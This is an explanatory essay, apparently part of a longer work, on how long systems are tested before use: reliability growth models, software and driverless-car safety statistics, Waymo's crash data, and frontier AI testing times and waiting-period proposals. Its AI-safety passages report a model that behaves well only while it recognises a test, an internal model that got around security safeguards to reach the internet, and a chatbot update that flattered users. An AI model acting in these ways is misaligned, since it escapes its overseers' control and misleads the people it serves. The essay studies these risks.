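Six sales across two shops are too few to show how a model treats customers over a year. Engineers often have similarly little data when they test machines. Since the 1960s, they have had methods for estimating how often a machine currently fails and how much more testing it needs.

### How the failure rate falls during testing

In *reliability growth testing*, engineers run a machine until it fails, find the cause, change the design and run it again. They use a mathematical model to track how the failure rate falls.

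The best-known model began with an observation by J. T. Duane of General Electric. According to SaRS's *Reliability Growth Models*, a handbook chapter from a British engineering society, he had data on five kinds of equipment, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. Duane plotted the total number of failures against total hours of testing, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell roughly on a straight line. In 1974 Larry Crow turned that line into a statistical model, which the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study for the US Department of Defense, describes as the industry standard in military testing. In Crow's model,

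expected failures by time t = λt^β.

Here λ sets the scale and β describes the growth. If β is 1, failures keep coming at a steady rate. If β is below 1, they come more and more slowly as engineers fix their causes. The current failure rate is the slope of this curve:

current failure rate = λβt^(β−1).

Suppose a new radio has failed 50 times in 1,000 hours of testing, and β is 0.6. The radio has averaged 20 hours between failures, but many of those failures came early, from faults that have since been fixed. The current failure rate equals β times the average rate, or 0.6 × 50/1,000 = 0.03 failures an hour, so the mean time between failures is now about 33 hours.

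If the army wants 100 hours between failures, the failure rate has to fall to a third of its present level. The rate is proportional to t^(−0.4), where t is total testing time, so t must grow by a factor of 3^(1/0.4), or about 15.6, to 15,600 hours. The engineers should expect about 210 more failures along the way.

Progress slows because the most frequent failures tend to appear first. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, points out that each remaining cause of failure takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less.

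The estimate of 15,600 hours is also much shakier than it looks. By formulas in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, 50 failures leave a 95% interval for the current mean time between failures that runs from about 22 to 51 hours. The margin of error on β matters even more for the forecast. With 50 failures, the data could easily fit any of these values:

| β | Current mean time between failures | Total testing needed to reach 100 hours |
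|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 hours | 6,250 hours |
| 0.6 | 33 hours | 15,600 hours |
| 0.7 | 29 hours | 65,000 hours |

The National Research Council's panel accepts growth models for planning tests and tracking progress, if someone has checked their assumptions. It doesn't support using them to predict when a system will reach its target. It expects proper checks would regularly show that such predictions fail beyond the very near future.

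### Failures that the curve leaves out

Suppose the radio also has a fault that starts a fire once every 100,000 hours on average. The chance of at least one fire in 15,600 hours of testing is about 14%. The fault has almost no effect on the mean time between failures, so the radio could meet its 100-hour target with the fault still in place, even though the fault might matter more to the crew than the other 260 failures together.

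Engineers can collect 15,600 hours quickly by running 20 radios for 780 hours each, but each radio will then have run for only about a month. A seal that cracks after a year of use won't crack during the test. This is the same problem as System B's delayed loss, and testing more radios doesn't solve it. The National Research Council warns that operational tests are poorly suited to finding metal fatigue and aging. It recommends accelerated tests, which use extra heat, vibration or load to wear parts out sooner. These tests work only if engineers understand the physics well enough to convert an hour of harsh treatment into hours of normal use.

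Fixes can cause new failures too. In Crow's formula, reliability improves smoothly while the machine runs, but it actually changes in steps when engineers alter the design. If they make a bad change in the last week of testing, nearly all the test hours used in the final estimate come from the earlier design. The curve also depends on conditions staying the same. A team that tests the radio in the cold, fixes what breaks and then moves to the desert may see the failure rate rise, even though the radio has fewer faults than before.

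### Weapons that failed their tests and were bought anyway

The National Research Council looked at 52 major US defense systems on which the Pentagon's testing office had reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011. Half failed to meet their reliability requirements, but all 52 went into full-rate production.

Longer tests would probably not have changed many of these decisions, because the existing tests had already found the problem. The panel says that recent programs with poor reliability commonly had far too many failures in the first round of testing. The military went ahead partly because it felt it needed the equipment urgently. It also tends to commit to large purchases before reliability problems are evident, so the government bears most of the cost of an unreliable system. By contrast, a company that sells unreliable cars pays for warranty repairs and loses customers.

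Most of the panel's advice therefore concerns what happens before and after the tests. Designers should build in reliability from the start, since the military's habit of starting with a poor design and improving it through testing had mostly failed. Contracts should make the reliability requirement binding and set aside money that can be spent only on testing. Near the end of development, the whole system should go through a realistic test. If it falls short, officials should formally review how the shortfall would affect missions and lifetime costs before they approve production. The panel also wants the services to record failures after deployment, when fatigue and aging appear.

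A sensible plan also leaves a margin. In one planning curve that the panel reproduces, the requirement is 65 hours between failures, but the developers aim for 90. They expect that figure to fall by about a tenth when soldiers take over from engineers, and they need the remaining margin to show with reasonable confidence that the system exceeds 65 hours.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

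Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain many faults that each appear very rarely. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM reported that many faults in the company's software would each appear only once in thousands of years of use. Most of the benefit from fixing faults in advance came from a small number that caused trouble often, and customers found those early. Because fixes sometimes introduced new errors, Adams thought the typical customer with well-used software should usually wait for a fault to cause trouble before installing the fix.

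He might be right. If a program has 1,000 faults that each surface once in 5,000 years, a customer will have a failure about every five years. Removing one fault reduces the failure rate by only 0.1%, so a fix with even a small chance of adding a fault that surfaces more often could easily do more harm than good.

A failure every five years is tolerable in an office but much too frequent in an airliner's controls. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Two pairs of researchers showed in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate such a low probability by testing. Ladkin (2005) calls their result a hard mathematical limit that smarter testing cannot overcome.

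Ricky Butler and George Finelli used conventional statistics. By the rule of three, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. With 1,000 computers running day and night, the test would still take 342 years.

Two teams can write the program separately, so that one version can take over if the other fails, but Butler and Finelli argued that this doesn't avoid the need for impractical amounts of testing. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same problems hard, so the failures may not be independent. If just one failure in 1,000 affects both versions, they will fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times too often. To confirm that the versions fail together rarely enough, a tester would again have to look for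 an event that happens less than once in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, instead asked how confident a reasonable person could be after a clean test. Suppose the tester starts with no idea of the failure rate r and treats all values as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, high values of r have become less plausible, and the probability attached to each value is proportional to e^(−rt). The chance of s more clean hours at a given r is e^(−rs). Averaging over all values of r gives

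chance of s more clean hours = t/(t + s).

A program that has run for some time without failing has only about even odds of running as long again without failing. To be 99% sure of one more failure-free year, the tester would first need 99 failure-free years.

This is too pessimistic for a program written by careful people, because the tester knows something about it beforehand. In the simplest version of the calculation, that knowledge counts as b extra clean hours, and the chance of s more clean hours after t hours of clean testing becomes (b + t)/(b + t + s). But to be 99% sure of a million more clean hours, the tester needs b and t to total 99 million, and a year of testing supplies only 8,760. Almost all the confidence has to come from b, which represents evidence from the design, mathematical proofs or experience with similar systems.

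In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether the software itself needs to be this reliable. A software failure doesn't always cause an accident, since a pilot may notice it and take over. And if engineers ground the fleet and correct a fault after it first causes a failure, it can't cause another. Both arguments work only if someone notices the failure in time.

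### How far must a driverless car drive?

Cars have an easier standard to meet than airliners because people are already killed on the roads so often. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe.

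By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode over six years.

Even this figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A car five times as safe as human drivers would still have a 45% chance of at least one death within 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far the cars would have to drive for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 20%.

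| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage estimates from RAND and two companies relied on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is right about cars that are much safer than human drivers. For a car five times as safe, the RAND formula gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million that even a car that never kills anyone would need. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles for an 87% chance of success, with the car allowed up to two deaths. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the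 normal distribution. It also matters little for the 11 billion miles, because about 100 people would die over that distance.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot projects, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has by far the most public evidence of any company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo (2026) put the total at a little over 220 million at the end of March. At that pace, its cars cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. Waymo collected nearly all of this evidence by carrying paying passengers, after it had decided that the cars were safe enough.

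Waymo compares its crash count with the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of streets in the same areas.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | −82% |
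| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury when one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The reduction in injuries is far too large to be luck. Even for serious-injury crashes, of which there were only three, the upper end of a 95% interval is about nine, less than a sixth of the number human drivers would have had.

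People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Empty cars could also bias the comparison, since they have no occupants to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. But airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in crashes that set them off is also 82%.

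Other evidence supports this. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo took part. Injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo than for human drivers overall, and 90% lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety features.

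*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage estimates. This can't show which of them crashes more often, but the results fit with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

The early results have also held up. An earlier study covering 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, and the present figure, after almost 40 times as much driving, is 82%. Waymo changed its cars, cities and method of comparison between the two, so the agreement is partly luck. Still, a short trial would have produced roughly the right estimate for injuries, and the longer one has found no late increase.

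Results for single cities are less certain. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception in the insurance institute's study, while Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. In Atlanta, Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A company whose cars were no safer than human drivers would still have a 15% chance of having none. A new competitor could therefore advertise a perfect record too, and customers would learn little from it about which company is safer.

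The evidence also covers only the conditions in which Waymo drives. The company leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too little on them, and none of its main cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar objection about the cars' reliance on streets mapped in advance.

### Deaths are still too few to count

Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate death rate because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. By June, its total mileage was just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum. If none of the three most serious crashes had killed anyone, the upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes would have been 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human figure of 1.09. If one of them had been fatal, the limit would have been 1.75.

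At its recent pace, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles in early July, but Kalra and Paddock's figure requires a record without deaths. It also rests on a national rate that includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, while Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. Counting vehicles instead of crashes can double the rate. If two human drivers each go 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. Comparing the human crash rate with Waymo's vehicle rate would then make Waymo look twice as dangerous as it is.

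The count of three may also rise. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" until it has the report, so the latest months are the most likely to be missing a serious crash, much as VIGOR's early cut-off date left out three heart attacks.

Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, because they have so few serious crashes of any kind. But this is inferred from injuries, and the data on deaths can't yet confirm it.

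### Minor crashes and simulated ones

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures, so a fleet can collect useful evidence on injuries within a few million miles. Using that evidence to draw conclusions about deaths means treating injuries as a surrogate endpoint.

A self-driving car could prevent small crashes without preventing deadly ones. If it never bumped into anything in a parking lot but occasionally drove at full speed without detecting a truck across its path, its crash rate would look excellent. Waymo's data are reassuring because the reduction in crashes is larger for more severe crashes. About one in 18 injury crashes involving human drivers was serious, compared with about one in 60 of Waymo's. Waymo also counts deaths and serious injuries together, because a system that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer if only serious injuries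 were counted.

Simulation lets developers test a system in deadly situations without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

These results show that the software doesn't make the mistakes that killed people in Chandler, but not whether it makes mistakes that human drivers don't. A car that mistook a reflection for an open road would cause a kind of crash that appears in no police file, so a simulation based on old crashes would never test for it. Engineers can add the situations they think of, but they need miles of driving on real roads to find the rest.

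Evidence from before the road test can also reduce the mileage needed, as b did in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message in which Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion as correct if accident-free miles are the only evidence. A developer with good simulations, a sound design and a strong record on injuries has more evidence than that. How many miles this other evidence can replace is a matter of judgment, and the developer benefits from a high estimate.

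### Does a software update reset the count?

Strigini also notes that the mileage calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. Both have changed at Waymo, whose 271.3 million miles combine every version of its software and hardware. The company defends this by pointing out that recent driving makes up most of the total, that safety researchers often pool different products, and that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. It relies on separate tests and reviews before each release.

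Pooled data is reasonable evidence of Waymo's effect on road safety so far, but it is weaker evidence about the company's latest software.

If Waymo released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles before being replaced. Even if nobody died, the upper limit on that version's death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. If each version were treated as a new system, none would drive nearly enough miles to show that its death rate was as low as that of human drivers.

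Counting injuries would give a much quicker answer. Over 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo about 11. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, the company would expect about 23 and have an 87% chance of noticing the increase within the month. The doubled rate would still be well below the rate for human drivers.

Most updates change only a small part of the software, so starting again from zero after each one would be too strict, but ignoring updates would be too lenient. Suppose that Waymo's death rate is a fifth of the human rate, and that an update has a 90% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of making deaths ten times as frequent. The update raises the expected death rate by 90%, and more than half of the expected deaths come from the case in which it made deaths more frequent. A month without a death would lower the probability of that case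 only from 10% to 7.4%.

So even an update that is probably harmless can make a long driving record much weaker evidence about the risk of deaths. How much weaker depends on how likely the change is to affect dangerous situations. A new screen for passengers shouldn't reduce confidence much, but a new system for recognizing pedestrians should reduce it a lot. Moving the same software onto freeways or into snow raises the same problem, because miles driven on dry city streets provide little evidence about how the car handles ice.

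## How long frontier AI models are tested before release

Waymo can check whether injuries rise after a software update because its cars already carry passengers. Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at any given time, have to make the release decision before the public has used the model, so they rely on their own tests and those of outside evaluators. In the cases since 2025 with published dates, the outside evaluators had between three working days and about four weeks for testing.

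### Testing times since 2025

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so some details may be wrong. But most entries quote the evaluator's own report or the system card, a document the developer publishes with a new model.

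| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | less than a week |
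| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent organizations, and the UK institute is part of the British government. A US government center also tested the two Opus models, with one week for each. Many developers disclose no testing times, so these models may not be typical.

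Earlier models seem to have been tested for longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, and outside testers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before launch. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the older ones cover a whole testing program, while the newer ones mostly cover one evaluator's access. The times also did not fall steadily. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, and it had three times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5.

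A developer's staff can have access to a model for much longer than outsiders do. According to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. During those months, Anthropic could watch the model at work but was also exposed to any harm it might do.

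Outside evaluators with little time sometimes reach no conclusion. Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26. It expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Declining was probably better than publishing a rushed test that found no problems, because readers could have mistaken that result for evidence of safety.

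### What the rules ask for

The closest thing to a minimum testing time is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. An appendix says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and for most "model evaluation methods". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says at one point that the code requires this, but "appropriate for most" is weaker than a requirement. Signing the code is also voluntary, though companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

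AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses similar language. It says that 20 business days "are often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 came close to the code's figure of 20 business days, or four weeks. METR first received a version of the model on July 10, exactly 20 business days before the August 7 release, and its evaluation took three of those four weeks. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, 15% of the code's figure.

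California's SB 53 is binding, but it sets no minimum testing time. According to AI Futures Notes, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before releasing a frontier model, they must publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks and what part outside evaluators played. A company could test a model for three days and still comply. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence about the results because acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and New York's takes effect at the start of 2027.

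On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

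### What an evaluator can do with more time

Testers need extra weeks mainly for work that people have to do, because in many tests they can get a larger sample quickly by running thousands of prompts at once. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, and mostly use public benchmarks and basic prompting, which reveal obvious problems.

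Suppose a model tries to break into a practice computer network and fails. Testers with only three days may have to report that it can't break in. With four weeks, they might discover that a tool they gave the model kept crashing, fix it, and then see the model succeed half the time. More time can also show that a model is less dangerous than it seemed, because testers can check whether an alarming result was a fluke.

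Some tests also take a long time to run. A tester with three days can't observe how an agent behaves after two weeks of continuous work, no matter how many copies run in parallel.

Outside evaluators are often limited by access as well as time. Many can't see a model's internal calculations, and Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers who could see them found dangerous abilities that questioning the model had missed completely. Two weeks of testing with full access could well reveal more than a month of sending prompts.

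Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. Their results can also go out of date, since developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. For example, METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released.

Another month of laboratory testing does very little to reveal slow harms. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, as long as the MIT trial of ChatGPT, but evaluators spend that time writing tests rather than tracking how people's lives change. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that some dangerous behavior may appear only when a model operates in complex real situations. More weeks of testing for dangerous abilities would not have stopped the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, because OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. A model that can recognize a test may also behave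 well only while the test lasts, so early good behavior is weaker evidence of how it will behave later.

### Risks before release

Testing before release can also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that, before release, employees could misuse a powerful model, thieves could steal it, and the model could act against its developer's wishes while working inside the company. METR therefore wants evaluations to begin earlier in development.

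OpenAI has since had a problem of this kind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after one inside the company got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

Delaying only the public release might make things worse. AI Futures Notes, a companion to the main blog of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the most dangerous step is letting a model do AI research inside the company. If the model has bad goals, it could pass them to its successors long before the public sees any of these models. The delay would also leave people outside the company knowing less about what AI can do and with less time to adapt.

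The strongest reason for delaying a release is the risk of misuse. A model that helps people build biological weapons is more dangerous when millions of people can use it than when only a few thousand employees can. AI Futures Notes accepts that a delay lowers this risk in the short term but doubts that it does so over several years, because defenders also learn from using the models.

### Proposals for a fixed wait

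*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before a company uses a new model for its own work. For each version it wanted to use, the company would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. For a set number of days afterwards, the company could use that version only for safety testing.

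The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a model keeps memories over a long task. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a developer needs a new model to counter one that is already causing damage.

The hash would let the auditor check that the version in use is the one the company tested, which METR couldn't assume with GPT-4.5. The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against banning this, partly because a ban would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Under the proposal, a company that submitted a new version every week could keep working, but always with a version at least ten days old.

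Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a similar rule in federal law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

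Anthropic has adopted a shorter and narrower version of annawang's proposal as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company writes, "we will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Employees could still use the model for other work from the first day, and nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the commitment.

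The shorter waits are modest testing periods. Ten days contain six to eight business days and 14 days contain ten, while the EU code specifies 20 business days. Sixty or 90 days would give evaluators plenty of time to design and repair their tests. But if only testers use a model during the wait, even 90 days of testing can't reveal a harm that comes from months of ordinary use.

Critics have mostly asked how much a wait would slow AI research. Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude remain before AI becomes extremely dangerous. Even if each wait delayed everything by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

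In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that 60-day waiting periods would delay superintelligence by 126 days and 14-day periods by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in an earlier essay that slowing down might gain a year or two.

The delay is so short because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster than the last. In a 60-day wait, the company gets through work that the new model would have done in 40 days, so it loses 20 days, not 60. Six generations would cost 120 days. In general, if a new model multiplies the speed of research by s, a wait of w days costs

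w × (1 − 1/s) days.

If each model made research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait would cost between five and six days.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reached similar figures. The group estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's, since both used the AI Futures Project's modeling, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model until at least January. Lifland's group estimates that a six-week delay of this kind would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

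These estimates are a good argument against relying on a short wait to slow AI down, but not against using it for testing. If evaluators find a serious flaw on day 40, the wait has been useful even if it barely slowed research. One weakness of a fixed wait as a safeguard is that it ends on schedule whatever the tests have found. Amodei would also give the government power to block a model's release or its use inside a company if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports this but expects the decisions to be contested, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risks.

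### Nine months behind

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer lag. In a passage that annawang quotes, it describes a rule under which only AIs "trained at least 9 months ago" could do AI research or help with it.

Limiting researchers to nine-month-old models would slow research far more than a 60-day wait. If new models arrive every three months and each makes research 50% faster than the last, a nine-month-old model is three generations behind the newest. Research would at first run at 1/1.5³, or about 30%, of the speed it could otherwise reach.

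A nine-month lag could also give evaluators evidence from public use, which a longer laboratory test can't. If the company released the model to the public at the start of the lag, people would have used it for most of a year before it helped to build a successor. AI Futures Notes favors public release before use in a company's own AI research for models that could do all or nearly all of that research. However, a model with an undetected flaw would then reach the public first, and other developers could use the model to speed up their own work unless the rule covered them too.

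The main objection to a long lag is competition. Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge the commercial cost of slowing down. Amodei opposes pausing AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A nine-month lag falls short of a pause, but if only American companies observed it, their Chinese competitors could catch up. In response, Lifland proposes seeking an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he accepts that America's lead over China is far shorter than that.

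The rule would also delay benefits. Read literally, it would keep the newest models out of AI safety research, which Anthropic's 14-day commitment still allows. Lifland doubts that companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI will solve the problem within a year or two, so for him this drawback is small. Someone who expects those plans to work would have a strong reason to prefer a shorter lag or an exemption for safety research.

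### When the next model arrives first

Developers release new models so often that a study following users for months may also end after its model has been replaced. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.5 had caused losses with System B's 90-day delay, the first losses would have appeared 17 days after Opus 4.6 was released. A developer could then reply that the findings concerned an old model.

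That reply is weaker than it sounds, because people often keep using a model after a newer one comes out. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Researchers who began a one-year study at its launch could have finished about nine months before its retirement, though they would have had to deal with OpenAI's updates during the study, including the one that made the model flatter users.

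Findings about one model may also apply to the next, as the misbehavior rates in Williams and colleagues' study suggest. But Opus 4.8 was much more honest than Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' simulated shop, so a study of the older model would have been a poor predictor of the newer one's behavior. Whether a finding carries over depends largely on what causes the harm. If a chatbot flatters users because its developer trains it on their thumbs-up ratings, later models trained the same way will probably flatter them too.

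Results about an old model can also improve the tests for new ones. If a year-long study found that nearly all the users who came to harm had started talking to the chatbot late at night in their first week, developers could watch for that pattern from the first week of the next release. This pattern would be a surrogate endpoint, and someone would have to check periodically that it still predicted the harm.

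Developers could also release models less often. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If the pause lasts, researchers will have more time to study models already in use before new ones replace them.

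## What the cases share and where they differ

Studying a model for longer helps if its trial misled because it ended too soon, but trials can mislead for other reasons. A trial may include too few exposures for a rare harm to occur, or it may measure the wrong thing. People may change their behavior after it ends, or the harm may fall on people whose losses aren't counted in the score. The table sorts ten cases by these causes. Its "too little time" category covers only harms that need time to appear even if nobody's behavior changes.

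| Case | Too few exposures | Too little time | Wrong measure | People change | Costs to others | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm drugs | partly | | **main** | | | Count deaths from the first dose |
| Cancer drugs approved on tumor shrinkage | | partly | **main** | | | Start a survival trial before approval |
| Rofecoxib | **main** | | | | | More patients, with a placebo group |
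| Ads on Google and Pandora | | | | **main** | | Keep people in the same group for months |
| Facebook's notifications | | | partly | **main** | | A year-long holdout |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | partly | | **main** | partly | | Test for flattery before launch |
| Cursor's early burst of code | | partly | | **main** | | Measure output for several months |
| Funds that sell crash insurance | **main** | | | | | Inspect the fund's positions |
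| Models running simulated shops | | | partly | | **main** | Read the emails and charge for lies |
| Waymo's death rate | **main** | | | | | More miles, with injuries as early evidence |

These marks are judgments, and the one for Cursor is the least certain because the evidence that programmers gave up on it is indirect. Waymo's row concerns an open question, since nobody has shown that its early results were wrong. The Pentagon's unreliable weapons have no row because tests revealed the failures and the military bought them anyway.

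Too little evaluation time isn't the main cause in any of the ten cases, and System B's loss on day 90 is invented, but some real harms do arrive late. *Assessment of Long-term Follow-up of Randomized Trial Participants* (Fitzpatrick, Perrier and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 113 trials in which researchers had kept tracking participants through death registers, hospital records and similar data. Some patients who had radiotherapy for bowel, womb or breast cancer later developed blood clots or second cancers. Another follow-up found a possible link between estrogens given to pregnant women and benign growths on the cervix in their daughters, which a trial that ended at birth could not have detected, however many women it enrolled.

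Lengthening the window is the direct way to detect such harms. It also works when people change slowly, as Pandora's listeners did. For rare harms, it helps only because it captures more uses, and adding people usually does that faster. Market crashes are an exception. A thousand funds selling crash insurance from 1992 to 1999 would all have gone through the same calm market, so including more funds would not have increased exposure to a crash.

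If the measure is wrong or leaves out someone's losses, a longer evaluation window may even make the error larger, as it would in the simulated shops.

### When brief trials favor aggressive systems

Brief trials favor aggressive systems when three conditions all hold: the system brings both early gains and late or rare harms, someone chooses by the early score, and no one checks for the harms in another way.

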